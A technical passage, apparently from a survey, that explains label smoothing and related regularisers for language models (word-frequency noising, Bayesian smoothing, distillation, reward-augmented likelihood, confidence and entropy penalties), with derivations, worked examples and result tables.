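The expected count of w as a context stays at c(w), because noising removes ε·c(w) occurrences and draws ε·T·f(w) = ε·c(w) new ones. Dividing the pair's count by c(w), and using f(w)/c(w) = 1/T, gives:

q(y|w) = (1−ε) p̂(y|w) + ε f(y)

This noising is interpolation with word frequencies at a fixed weight. Suppose a corpus of a million tokens contains "the" 50,000 times and "San" 200 times, never followed by "the". With ε = 0.1, noising creates the pair "San the" 0.1 × 0.0002 × 50,000 = 1 time on average. The model therefore gives "the" a probability of 1/200 after "San", which is ε·f("the") = 0.1 × 0.05.

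In a longer context, noising affects each token independently, so the resulting prediction mixes predictions from every subset of the context. With two tokens and ε = 0.1, both are kept 81% of the time, only the first 9%, only the second 9% and neither 1%. With 35 tokens, all are kept only 2.5% of the time.

Xie and colleagues derive the same kind of mixture for blank noising, which replaces tokens with a placeholder. Their formula averages predictions over noised copies of the context, but they evaluate the model on clean text. The bigram result for word-frequency noise still holds on clean text, because the counts after w already include the pairs that noising created. With blank noising, however, a bigram table would have one row for w, built only from pairs in which w was not replaced, and another for the placeholder. The row for w would equal p̂(·|w), with no smoothing. Any smoothing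 that blanks produce on clean text must therefore come from parameters that the network shares between contexts with and without blanks.

A more elaborate variant imitates Kneser–Ney smoothing by noising w with probability ε₀ times the number of different tokens that follow w, divided by w's count c(w). A word that occurs once is noised with probability ε₀. If "Humpty" occurs 20 times, always before "Dumpty", its probability is only ε₀/20, so the pair usually survives. The replacements come from the distribution that Kneser–Ney uses to redistribute probability, and the variant also replaces the predicted token. On average, it takes as much in total from the counts after w as Kneser–Ney does with a discount of ε₀, but it takes from each count in proportion to its size, whereas Kneser–Ney takes the same amount from each.

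The researchers then checked whether noised networks behave like smoothed n-gram models. They trained networks on the Penn Treebank (929,000 training tokens, 10,000-word vocabulary) with word-frequency noise at rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.25. They then measured the average KL divergence between each network's predictions on validation text and two fixed distributions, uniform and word-frequency. The networks trained with noise were closer to both distributions than the one trained without it, more clearly so for word frequencies. Any method that flattens predictions brings them nearer to uniform, so the movement towards word frequencies is better evidence that the noise acts like interpolation.

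A second test covered word pairs and triples in the validation text that never occur in the training text. To isolate the effect, Xie and colleagues compared models with nearly the same perplexity on the whole validation set:

| Noise | Perplexity of last word, 15,062 unseen pairs | Perplexity of last word, 43,051 unseen triples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,881 | 381 |
| Blanks | 2,760 | 372 |
| Word frequencies | 2,612 | 365 |

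With word-frequency noise, the loss on unseen pairs fell by about 0.10 per token. Unseen pairs make up about a fifth of the validation text, so for overall perplexity to stay level, the loss on seen pairs must have risen by about 0.025. Blanks reduced the loss on unseen pairs by less than half as much, as one would expect if they act only through shared parameters.

Noising adds little computation to training, since it needs only word counts collected beforehand and a few random draws per batch. Every pass over the corpus gets fresh noise. Prediction takes no longer than it does without noising.

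### Noising as Bayesian inference

*Variational Smoothing in Recurrent Neural Network Language Models* (Kong, Melis and colleagues, 2019) gives noising a second interpretation. Replacing "Paris" with "the" in the context amounts to using the vector of "the" for "Paris", so noising is a random draw of the network's parameters. Bayesian training looks for a distribution over parameters close to the posterior, which combines a prior belief with the data. For each word's vector, Kong and colleagues choose a mixture of narrow Gaussians. The draw centres on the word's own vector with probability 1−ε, and on the vector of a word drawn from f with probability ε.

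Training also keeps this distribution close to a standard normal prior, which adds a penalty on the squared length of each vector. Under the mixture, the penalty on word i's vector is proportional to 1 − ε + εK·f(i). A word of average frequency gets a weight of 1, while a word that makes up 5% of the text gets about 51 in a vocabulary of 10,000 with ε = 0.1. The paper's printed coefficient omits the frequency of the substitute word and has a sign error, which together would make the coefficient negative for any realistic vocabulary. The paper describes the penalty as heavier on vectors that noising draws more often, which agrees with the corrected form.

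Under the Bayesian reading, feeding the network clean text at prediction time means using the single likeliest vector for each word. Bayesian practice is to use the mean instead, so Kong and colleagues replace the vector eᵢ with (1−ε)eᵢ + ε Σ f(v)eᵥ, which moves each word's vector slightly towards the average vector.

Adding noise at prediction time as well, and averaging over twenty samples, raised the validation perplexity of a model with Kneser–Ney noise from 75.0 to 96.5. Some of that rise comes from averaging log-probabilities, which always gives a worse score than averaging probabilities. The bigram derivation also suggests that a model trained with word-frequency noise has already learned the mixture, so noise at prediction time would smooth it twice. The Bayesian version with the mean had lower perplexity than plain noising in every comparison, but it also changed the penalty and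 the sharing of input and output vectors, so the mean may not explain all of the improvement.

### A separate language model

A model trained on other text can supply information missing from the training data. In *Language Model Prior for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, Baziotis, Haddow and Birch (2020) had only 192,000 Turkish–English and 276,000 German–English sentence pairs, so they trained language models on 3 million sentences in the target language alone. At each position, the language model predicts the next token from the translation so far, without seeing the source sentence. This prediction serves as s. The method requires training the language model once and running it at every step of training the translation model. Earlier methods combined the two models' predictions and also needed the language model during translation.

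Baziotis and colleagues call label smoothing an uninformative prior, and they trained their language model without it to keep the model's predictions informative. The language model and the translation model must share a vocabulary, which makes it harder to use a ready-made language model. They saw no measurable gain from large pretrained models such as GPT-2. They suspect that GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens was too large for such small corpora, and that the translation model was too small to learn from GPT-2.

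Their penalty is the reverse divergence KL(q‖s), so the equivalence with mixing does not hold. The two directions treat disagreement between the language model and the data very differently. With mixing, the observed token keeps a probability of at least 1−ε whatever s is. The reverse penalty gives no such guarantee. With a penalty weight of 0.5 (ε = 1/3 for mixing), these are the best predictions for the observed token:

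| Language model's probability for the observed token | Mixing, KL(s‖q) | Reverse penalty, KL(q‖s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 0.0001 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

The reverse penalty makes the model more confident where the language model agrees with the data. When the language model gives the correct word, such as a rare name copied from the source, a very low probability, the penalty pulls the model much further from the data than mixing does. Baziotis and colleagues argue that their penalty leaves the translation model free to deviate from the language model. It does leave more freedom than methods that multiply the two models' probabilities at every step, but less than mixing does.

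They compute the penalty at a temperature of 2, dividing all scores by 2 before the softmax, which flattens both distributions. Translation quality was then less sensitive to the penalty's weight. At a temperature of 1, quality began to fall when the penalty was weighted equally with the data. The researchers attribute this to the model paying too little attention to the source sentence.

### Teachers and the model's own predictions

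In knowledge distillation, s comes from a teacher, a model already trained for the same task. The method began as a way to compress large networks into small ones. In self-distillation, the teacher and student have the same architecture, so s consists of predictions from an earlier version of the model.

Zhang and Sabuncu (2020), in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, treat the teacher's predictions as label smoothing with a different s for each example. Raising the temperature flattens these predictions until, in the limit, they are uniform, which gives ordinary label smoothing. Zhang and Sabuncu trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, then trained a copy entirely on the first network's predictions (ε = 1), and repeated this for ten generations. The copy can still learn the task because its teacher learned from the labels.

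Accuracy generally rose over the generations, as did the entropy of the teacher's predictions and the variation in its confidence from image to image. In a second experiment, a single teacher at a higher temperature produced better students than all ten generations had. The entropy of its predictions kept rising with temperature, but the variation in confidence levelled off at a temperature of about 2.5, roughly where the students' accuracy stopped improving. Zhang and Sabuncu conclude that s should be more confident about typical images than ambiguous ones, which a uniform s cannot be. The evidence is a correlation, since raising the temperature changes both the entropy and the variation in confidence.

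Self-distillation requires fully training a teacher, then running an extra forward pass through it at every step of the student's training. Saving the teacher's predictions instead would take about 200 kilobytes of storage per token for a vocabulary of 50,000.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the teacher can require less computation. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) uses the model itself as the teacher, with the correct answer and a request to repeat it added to the prompt, while the student gets only the question. At each token of the correct answer, training minimises the forward divergence from the teacher's prediction to the student's, with no separate term for the data (ε = 1 again). The teacher's parameters are a slow moving average of the student's. Neither copy generates text, so the extra computation is one forward pass with a longer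 prompt.

To find out where this teacher puts its probability, the researchers ran about 200 training prompts for a tool-use task through Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and looked at positions where it gave the correct token a probability of at most 0.85. The alternatives were often reasonable, such as "mass" for "weight" or "influenced" for "impacted". They also depended on context. Across 41 occurrences of "Next", the teacher's top alternative was one of seven different tokens, whereas smoothing that ignores context would produce the same one every time.

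At these positions, the average probability of the correct token was 0.55 for the teacher, 0.94 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.86 after distillation. The student stays above 0.55 because the teacher moves towards the student during training.

The original model's predictions without the answer in its prompt are a poor choice to mix in when the material is new to it. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on questions about news from after its training, only 1.5% of which it could answer beforehand. They added a forward KL penalty towards the original model, and at weights of 0.3 or more, accuracy was well below that of ordinary fine-tuning. A weight of 0.3 is equivalent to ε = 0.23, so nearly a quarter of the target came from the original model.

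### Similar words and similar contexts

Smoothing can also use embeddings, the vectors with which language models represent words and contexts, to decide where the probability goes. Elbayad, Besacier and Verbeek (2018), in *Token-level and sequence-level loss smoothing for RNN language models*, give more of it to words that resemble the observed one. Their s(y) is proportional to exp(sim/τ), where sim is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of y and the observed word, and a higher temperature τ spreads s more widely. They also subtract a term that is largest when the two words are equally common, which moves probability from common words to rare ones and from rare words to common ones. Embeddings trained on their own data, a set of image captions, worked better than general ones trained on Wikipedia and news.

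This s depends on the observed word but not on the context, so one pass over all pairs of words is enough to compute it. Without the context, it can give probability to wrong words. After "The capital of France is", it would probably favour "London" and "Berlin", which are close to "Paris" in meaning but wrong.

Semantic smoothing instead averages the next-token distributions of similar contexts. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (Balasundaram, Narashiman and colleagues, 2026) argues that if scores change only gradually with the embedding of the context, contexts with nearby embeddings must have similar next-token distributions. The paper applies this to bigram models, where the context is one word. It averages each word's next-word distribution with those of up to 50 words with nearby embeddings, so the estimate for "enormous" can use data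 from "big".

The weight on each source depends on its estimated error. In the experiments on natural text, the weight is inversely proportional to that error. For w itself, the estimated error is (d−1)/(2c(w)), where d is the estimated number of different words that can follow w. A neighbour's error grows with its distance from w and with the sparsity of its own counts. Suppose d is 100 and there is one neighbour with an error of 10. If w occurs 3 times, its own error is 16.5, and its data get 38% of the weight. If w occurs 3,000 times, its error is 0.0165 and its data get 99.8%. Unlike label smoothing, this method smooths less when w occurs more often.

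For a bigram model, finding neighbours takes one search over the vocabulary, which has 66,753 words in these experiments. Longer contexts are far more numerous, and Balasundaram and colleagues name searching among all the context embeddings as the main obstacle. They mix finished probability tables and do not train a neural network on the result.

### Whole texts as targets

A smoothing distribution can also cover entire outputs, such as all possible translations of a sentence. In *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016) give each output a target probability proportional to exp(r/τ), where the reward r measures its similarity to the correct output. If the reward is the negative edit distance, each insertion, deletion or substitution divides an output's probability by the same factor. For each training example, they draw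 a new output from this distribution and train on it with ordinary maximum likelihood.

Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus has the same optimum, but it minimises the reverse divergence. It must also sample from the model as it changes, which can double the time each gradient step takes. Norouzi and colleagues sample from a fixed distribution, so the sampling can run alongside data loading. They first draw a number of edits, then a random output with that many edits.

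In the paper's speech recognition experiments, more than 60% of outputs of length 20 stayed intact at τ = 0.6. At τ = 0.9 almost none stayed intact, and 5 to 9 edits were common. The best recogniser used τ = 0.9, so it rarely trained on a correct transcript. These figures do not match the paper's counting formula, which would leave fewer than one output in 400 intact at τ = 0.6 with the 61 speech sounds used. The temperatures must therefore be on a different scale, and the share of intact outputs is a better guide to the amount of smoothing than τ.

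If only substitutions are allowed, the probability of a text with d substitutions is proportional to exp(−d/τ), which is a product over positions. At each position, the correct token is e^(1/τ) times as likely as any other, and all the others are equally likely. This is the label-smoothing target. For K = 50,000 and ε = 0.1, the two match when 1/τ is 13.0, the gap in scores that label smoothing produces. Unlike in label smoothing, the substituted tokens also become context for later predictions, so smoothing over whole texts by substitution is label smoothing combined with uniform input noising.

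Elbayad and colleagues modified this method by drawing substitutes from the words in the current batch, which brings the noise closer to word frequencies. For rewards such as BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with a reference, normalising the target would require an infeasible sum over all possible outputs. They therefore drew samples by substitution and reweighted them by reward.

Each sampled text normally needs its own pass through the network, so L samples take L+1 passes, including one for the correct text. The "lazy" version takes only one pass because it predicts the substituted tokens from the network's states on the correct text, which means the substitutions are not part of the context. With uniform substitutes and the distance reward, this version is label smoothing in the form of random relabelling.

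## Penalties on the model's entropy

The methods described so far mix a second distribution into the data, explicitly or through noise. An entropy penalty instead depends only on the model's prediction q, and adds a multiple of its entropy H(q) to the loss. A negative multiple favours predictions that spread their probability, and a positive multiple favours predictions that concentrate it. Researchers have proposed both signs for fine-tuning, for different uses of the model.

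### The confidence penalty

Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, subtracted the entropy from the maximum-likelihood loss:

loss = −ln q(y|x) − β · H(q(·|x))

Since H(q) = ln K − KL(q‖u), this confidence penalty equals β·KL(q‖u) up to a constant. Label smoothing adds the forward divergence KL(u‖q), whereas the confidence penalty adds the reverse one. (The paper prints the label-smoothing penalty with a minus sign, which would reward the model for moving away from u. It should be a plus.)

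With a reverse penalty the best prediction is not a simple mixture, but it still has an exact formula. Take a context that occurs once, and let a be the probability of the observed token and b that of each other token. At the minimum, moving a little probability between tokens leaves the loss unchanged, so the derivative is the same for all of them:

−1/a + β(ln a + 1) = β(ln b + 1)

This gives b = a·exp(−1/(βa)), and since the probabilities sum to one:

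a · [1 + (K−1) · exp(−1/(βa))] = 1

For K = 32,000 and β = 0.1, the solution gives the target token probability a = 0.834 and each other token about five millionths. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 gives the target token 0.900 and each other token about three millionths.

Unlike label smoothing, the confidence penalty takes more probability from the observed token when the vocabulary is larger. At β = 0.1 the observed token keeps a probability of 0.97 in a vocabulary of 1,000 and 0.78 in one of 100,000. Moving a small amount of probability δ away from the observed token lowers the log-likelihood by about δ, and spreading it over K tokens raises the entropy by at least δ ln K. The penalty therefore moves a large share of the probability once β approaches 1/ln K, which is about 0.096 for 32,000 tokens. Near that point the result is very sensitive to β. With 32,000 tokens, the unobserved tokens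 together get less than 0.01% of the probability at β = 0.05, 17% at 0.1 and 52% at 0.2.

The two penalties also act differently during training. Pereyra and colleagues show that the derivative of the entropy with respect to a token's score is q(y)·(−ln q(y) − H(q)), so the push on each token scales with its probability. With β = 0.1, a token with a probability of one in a billion gets an upward push of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 gives it a push of 3 × 10⁻⁶, more than a thousand times as large. The confidence penalty therefore acts mainly on tokens that already have a fairly high probability, even though its optimum gives all unobserved tokens the same probability.

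On the Penn Treebank, Pereyra and colleagues tried penalty weights up to 3 and chose 2.0. Test perplexity fell from 78.4 to 74.7, compared with 76.6 for label smoothing. By the formula above, the optimum for a one-hot target at a weight of 2 would give the observed word a probability of only 7% in a vocabulary of 10,000. This is harmless here because the network had heavy dropout (random switching-off of units) and never came close to memorising individual words. The one-hot optimum matters more for large models that can memorise.

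### The family between the two penalties

Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020), in *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, joined the two penalties in one family. Let m = (1−α)u + αq be a mixture of the uniform distribution and the prediction, with α between 0 and 1. The penalty is the entropy of the mixture minus the mixture of the entropies, rescaled:

J_α = [H(m) − (1−α)H(u) − αH(q)] / (α(1−α))

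As α approaches 0, this becomes KL(q‖u), the confidence penalty. As α approaches 1, it becomes KL(u‖q), the label-smoothing penalty. At α = 1/2, it is four times the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric in q and u.

The members of the family differ most sharply in how they treat tokens with zero probability. The forward divergence, KL(u‖q), is infinite if any token has probability zero. KL(q‖u) stays finite because it weights each token by q, and q ln q tends to zero as q does. Between these extremes, m is positive for every token, so the penalty is always finite. For a model that puts all its probability on one of 32,000 tokens, the penalty is 10.4 at α = 0, about 2.8 at α = 1/2 and infinite at α = 1.

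Meister and colleagues consider this a drawback of label smoothing, because part of modelling language is learning which sequences cannot occur. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so they compared trained models of equal entropy by the share of words whose probability fell below a threshold. With label smoothing, 38% of words had a probability below e⁻¹⁰ (about 45 in a million), against 54% with the confidence penalty. Below e⁻¹⁵, where one might call a probability effectively zero, the difference was small, at 0.0% against 0.7%.

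They then tuned α and the penalty's weight on several translation tasks. These are the BLEU scores for three of them:

| Penalty | German–English, WMT | German–English, IWSLT | French–English, TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.1 | 35.7 | 35.2 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 31.3 | 36.9 | 36.5 |
| Label smoothing, tuned | 31.7 | 37.2 | 37.5 |
| Confidence penalty, tuned | 31.6 | 37.5 | 37.4 |
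| Best intermediate α | 32.0 | 37.5 | 37.6 |

Scores varied by less than 0.16 between random seeds in nearly all cases. Most of the gain over standard label smoothing came from a larger weight, with tuned values corresponding to ε between 0.26 and 0.41. Once each penalty had a suitable weight, the choice among them mattered little. The model's entropy was much more closely related to BLEU than α was, with a normalised mutual information of about 0.25 against 0.05. A statistical test still found that α had some effect at equal entropy, and good results covered a wider range of weights when α was near 0, so Meister and colleagues recommend the confidence penalty over label smoothing.

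Pereyra and colleagues had found label smoothing slightly better for translation, but the penalty weights they tried were 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5. Only the first of these falls between 0.28 and 0.95, the range of the best weights in the later study.

### Keeping answers varied after fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, a prompt usually comes with one response, although many others would be acceptable. Losing those alternatives matters when developers later sample several answers and keep the best. It also matters in later reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its own sampled answers and rewards the correct ones, because the model learns little if its samples are all alike.

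Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, attribute the loss of variety to the training step itself. Suppose four tokens have probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and the third occurs in the data. Maximum likelihood raises its score in proportion to 0.8 and lowers the others in proportion to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Every alternative loses probability, even a plausible one such as "tea" where the data have "coffee", and this continues until the alternatives have no probability left.

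Their method, GEM (Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization), starts from a rule in which only the model's most probable token loses score, and the update stops once the observed token is the most probable. For neural training they soften this rule with a second distribution r, an opposing player. The model minimises −ln q(y) + Σ r ln q, while r maximises Σ r ln q + β·H(r). The solution for r is proportional to q^(1/β), which is a sharpened copy of the prediction for β < 1. With β = 0.5 the four probabilities become (0.53, 0.30, 0.13, 0.03), so the observed token's strongest rival loses relatively more score and the weakest loses hardly any. With β = 1, r equals q and GEM is ordinary maximum likelihood.

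Li and colleagues relate the game to minimising the reverse divergence from the data with an entropy bonus. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) gives a simpler description, proving that GEM has the same gradient as maximum likelihood on scores divided by β. The derivative with respect to each score is r − p̂, so at the optimum r = p̂ and the prediction is proportional to p̂^β. GEM therefore makes the probabilities of observed tokens more even but leaves unseen tokens at zero. For example, with observed frequencies of (2/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0) and β = 0.5, the best prediction is (0.586, 0.414, 0, 0, 0).

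When a context occurs only once in the training data, GEM has the same optimum as maximum likelihood, with all probability on the observed token. GEM keeps more variety on such examples because it approaches that optimum more slowly. If the observed token has probability 0.9 and one other token has 0.1, maximum likelihood raises the observed token's score by 0.1, while GEM with β = 0.5 raises it by only 0.012. Klypa and Cherednichenko point out that fine-tuning ends long before the model converges, so the two losses produce different models. More training should narrow the difference.

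Li and colleagues tested GEM on models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, it beat maximum likelihood by 5 points in chat and 8 in code generation with repeated sampling. It often matched the baselines with half as many samples, and it reduced the loss of earlier abilities during fine-tuning by 83%.

### Raising entropy only at selected tokens

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning While Staying Curious*, added a plain entropy bonus to keep answers varied while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 46,000 mathematics problems. A weight of β = 0.06 did not reliably improve accuracy. At 0.08 or more, some predictions became nearly uniform and training grew unstable. The one-hot formula predicts this narrow range between too weak and too strong a bonus. With the roughly 152,000-token vocabulary of the Qwen2.5 models, the unobserved tokens together get 0.8% of the probability at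 β = 0.06, 11% at 0.08 and 24% at 0.1.

The bonus also raised entropy on tokens where this did harm. On three tests of science and general knowledge, average accuracy was 51.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, 50.4% with the bonus on every token, and 52.3% with the bonus on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Wang and colleagues observe that low-entropy tokens are often names and numbers, while high-entropy ones include words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where the reasoning can branch.

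CurioSFT uses a slowly updated copy of the model as its teacher. A temperature above 1 flattens the teacher's predictions but keeps the tokens in the same order. At each position, a formula sets how much entropy to add, from about 0.04 where the teacher is certain to nearly 0.5 where it is very uncertain. A search then finds the temperature that adds that much, within limits of 1.1 and 1.5. A penalty on the squared difference in log-probability draws the model being trained towards the teacher. CurioSFT increased the time per training step from 43.2 to 53.9 seconds.

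*SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) uses a rule that takes less computation and involves only the observed token's probability, p. It adds (p − 1/2)² to the loss at positions where the two most likely tokens have a low combined probability. The best setting excluded 70% of positions.

At the weight SED-SFT uses, its penalty does not stop p from rising to 1, although the paper describes it as pushing p towards 0.5. The derivative of −ln p + (p − 1/2)² is (2p + 1)(p − 1)/p, which is negative for every p below 1, so the loss keeps falling until p = 1. The penalty instead changes the speed of learning. At p = 0.9 the push towards the observed token is 28% of its usual strength, while below p = 0.5 it is slightly stronger than usual. SED-SFT therefore resembles GEM in that both slow learning on tokens the model has mostly learned, and neither keeps probability on alternatives if training goes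 on long enough.

Both groups measured average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks after fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning. In each cell, the first figure is after fine-tuning and the second after reinforcement learning:

| Fine-tuning loss | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (CurioSFT study) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct (SED-SFT study) | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (SED-SFT study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 48.5, 53.7 | 43.3, 56.0 | 22.3, 35.7 |
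| GEM | 49.3, 56.2 | 40.9, 55.5 | 20.6, 32.7 |
| CurioSFT | 51.0, 58.7 | – | – |
| SED-SFT | – | 42.3, 57.2 | 22.0, 37.7 |

SED-SFT was slightly worse than maximum likelihood after fine-tuning and better after reinforcement learning, as one would expect if it trades immediate accuracy for variety. But the evidence is thin, because Chen and colleagues tried six settings on the Llama model and only the one they report gained about 2 points over maximum likelihood. Three others gained at most 1.3 points and two did worse than maximum likelihood. GEM helped in the CurioSFT study and hurt in the SED-SFT study, so whether it helps before reinforcement learning seems to depend on the model and the training set-up.

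Higher entropy did not always improve accuracy. In the CurioSFT study, GEM's models had an average entropy of 0.66 against 0.43 for CurioSFT, but were less accurate. In the same table, ordinary fine-tuning raised average entropy from the base model's 0.15 to 0.31. However, Wang and colleagues show entropy falling rapidly during fine-tuning, which suggests that it first rose while the model learned a new style of answer.

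Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, go further and drop the demonstrated token from the loss at uncertain positions. They rank tokens by entropy and by KL(q‖original model), and drop those in the top share of either ranking. At those positions the loss contains only an entropy bonus and a penalty for moving away from the original model. After fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on 3,000 examples, single-attempt accuracy was 41.7%, against 41.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. The chance that at least one of 32 attempts was right rose more, from 63.3% to 68.4%.

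### A comparison of the losses

Klypa and Cherednichenko compare losses on writing tasks as well as mathematics. Besides maximum likelihood and GEM, they test focal loss, which multiplies each token's loss by (1−q)^γ and so gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts well. They also test λ-PR, another reweighted likelihood, which ignores tokens above a probability threshold. Their own loss, TOFU, combines focal weighting with GEM's temperature.

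They fine-tuned six general models on a standard set of instructions and measured Self-BLEU, the overlap between a model's different responses to one prompt. Another language model rated quality from 0 to 5. For mathematics they fine-tuned three specialised models and tested them on three benchmarks. The table averages their results, with the writing figures taken from a set of short prompts:

| Loss | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Quality | Problems solved at least once | Answers correct |
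|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 16.1 | 3.57 | – | – |
| Maximum likelihood | 43.6 | 4.13 | 62.8% | 38.1% |
| λ-PR | 3.3 | 2.23 | – | – |
| Focal loss | 27.8 | 4.03 | – | – |
| GEM | 25.9 | 3.98 | 61.9% | 39.7% |
| TOFU | 20.9 | 3.95 | 66.5% | 35.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made responses to the same prompt much more alike. Focal loss, GEM and TOFU recovered much of the lost variety with a drop in quality of 0.1 to 0.2 points, while λ-PR produced text too poor to be useful. In mathematics, TOFU solved more problems at least once, although fewer of its individual answers were right. GEM got more individual answers right but solved fewer problems at least once, mostly because of the GSM8K benchmark, where it solved fewer on all three models. A loss that makes the wording of stories more varied therefore does not necessarily make a model try a wider range of solutions to a problem.

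### Minimising entropy when a checker decides

Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Entropy Regularization*, propose the opposite sign:

loss = −ln q(y|x) + β · H(q(·|x))

They consider tasks where a program can check the answer and many answers pass, such as mathematics problems and coding exercises. The training data contain one correct solution per problem. They judge a model by the total probability it gives to wrong answers, which they call the verifier risk. The likelihood depends only on the demonstrated answer, so two models can fit the data equally well and still differ in how often they are wrong.

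In their counterexample, each question has three possible answers, of which 1 and 2 are correct and 3 is wrong. The expert who supplies the data chooses between the correct answers at random, with probabilities (1/2, 1/2, 0). The learner must choose between this expert's distribution and a large set of alternatives. For each question, an alternative predicts either (5/8, 1/8, 1/4) or (1/8, 5/8, 1/4), and the set contains every combination of these choices across questions.

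If each question occurs only once in the training data, some alternative to the expert's distribution happens to favour the demonstrated answer every time. Its average loss is −ln(5/8) = 0.47, compared with ln 2 = 0.69 for the expert's distribution. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the alternative, which is wrong a quarter of the time, even though the expert's distribution is available and never wrong. A larger sample does not help if the pool of questions grows with it, because for every sample size there is a pool large enough that the sampled questions are all different with probability greater than 1/8.

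The expert's distribution has an entropy of 0.69 and each alternative has one of 0.90, so their penalised losses are 0.69 + 0.69β and 0.47 + 0.90β respectively. The expert's distribution has the lower loss when β exceeds about 1.08.

The example depends on the restricted choice of candidates, since every candidate that is more confident about the demonstrated answer must also give more probability to the wrong one. A model free to put all its probability on the demonstrated answer would have zero loss and never be wrong on a training question. For a real model, the result depends on whether fitting one solution per problem puts probability on wrong answers to new problems, which is an empirical question.

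The paper's theorem uses a generalised penalty, S_α(q) = (Σ q^α)^(1/(1−α)), which measures the effective number of answers the model allows. As α approaches 1 it becomes e^H, and as α approaches 0 it becomes the plain number of answers with non-zero probability. In the example that count is 2 for the expert and 3 for the alternatives. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The expert's distribution is among the candidates and gives probability only to correct answers.
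- The candidates have only finitely many patterns of which answers they allow for each question.
- Every probability is either zero or at least some fixed η.

Under these conditions, the learner's verifier risk converges to zero in probability if the weight on S_α grows without limit and α shrinks to zero as the sample grows. In the proof, the likelihood rules out any candidate that excludes a demonstrated answer, and the penalty rules out candidates that allow more answers than necessary. With finitely many patterns, a large enough sample rules out all such candidates at once.

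Dhanakshirur and colleagues argue that the condition on η is natural because a softmax never assigns zero probability. But a softmax expert would then give some probability to wrong answers, which violates the first assumption. Softmax candidates would also all allow every answer, so they would have the same count and the limiting penalty would be the same for all of them. The theorem explains why the penalty might help, but it doesn't cover the models in the experiments, which use Shannon entropy (the ordinary H) at each token with a fixed weight.

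The experiments fine-tuned Qwen2.5 instruction models by LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. The table gives accuracy with greedy decoding, where the model always outputs its likeliest token, and with random sampling at a temperature of 0.8:

| Task and model size | Greedy: no penalty | Greedy: best weight | Sampled: no penalty | Sampled: best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K), 1.5 billion | 49.1% | 58.2% (β = 8) | 38.3% | 57.3% (β = 8) |
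| Python exercises (MBPP), 1.5 billion | 52.7% | 57.1% (β = 1) | 42.2% | 52.4% (β = 1) |
| Competition mathematics (MATH), 7 billion | 42.0% | 47.2% (β = 4) | 37.0% | 46.8% (β = 8) |

The gains are much larger than the variation between random seeds. They are about twice as large under sampling as under greedy decoding, partly because, as the paper acknowledges, sampling from a sharper distribution at temperature 0.8 is like sampling from the original at a lower temperature. Greedy accuracy is therefore the cleaner measure. On MBPP it fell back to 53–54% at penalty weights of 3 and 6, while on GSM8K it was still rising at 8, the largest weight tried.

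Weights this large can reverse the effect of the likelihood term. Suppose the model gives 0.7 to its own preferred token and 0.3 to the demonstrated one. Maximum likelihood raises the demonstrated token's score by 0.7, and the entropy term lowers it by 0.178β, so above β = 3.9 the model moves further from the demonstration. At the best weights for the two mathematics tasks, the method partly strengthens the model's existing preferences instead of imitating the demonstrations. This fits a 2025 result by Shivam Agarwal and colleagues, which the paper cites, that minimising entropy on a model's own unlabelled outputs also improved its mathematics and coding. The tables have no row for the models before fine-tuning, so it is unclear from them whether the penalty adds skill or limits the damage that fine-tuning does to models that could already solve many of these problems.

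In a control experiment to test the proposed mechanism, the researchers removed the reasoning from the GSM8K solutions, so that only one target was correct. The gain largely vanished. Accuracy was 11.2% without the penalty and rose by at most 1.7 points before falling to 5.6% at β = 8. The researchers do not claim the small rise as an effect. They had predicted that the penalty would not help when only one answer is acceptable. The result is also consistent with the penalty strengthening the model's own preferences, since those are mostly wrong guesses without reasoning steps.

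The version of the penalty closest to the theorem worked worst. Values of α from 0.5 to 2 gave similar results on GSM8K. α = 0.1 gave no clear gain, and at α = 0.25 with a weight of 8, accuracy fell to 18.8%.

### Which goal favours which sign

The five-token example shows what each objective does to a context seen twice before a and once before b. All the weights are 0.5, which for label smoothing means ε = 1/3:

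| Objective | a | b | Each of c, d, e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Label smoothing | 0.511 | 0.289 | 0.067 |
| Confidence penalty | 0.535 | 0.332 | 0.044 |
| GEM | 0.586 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Entropy minimisation | 0.774 | 0.226 | 0 |

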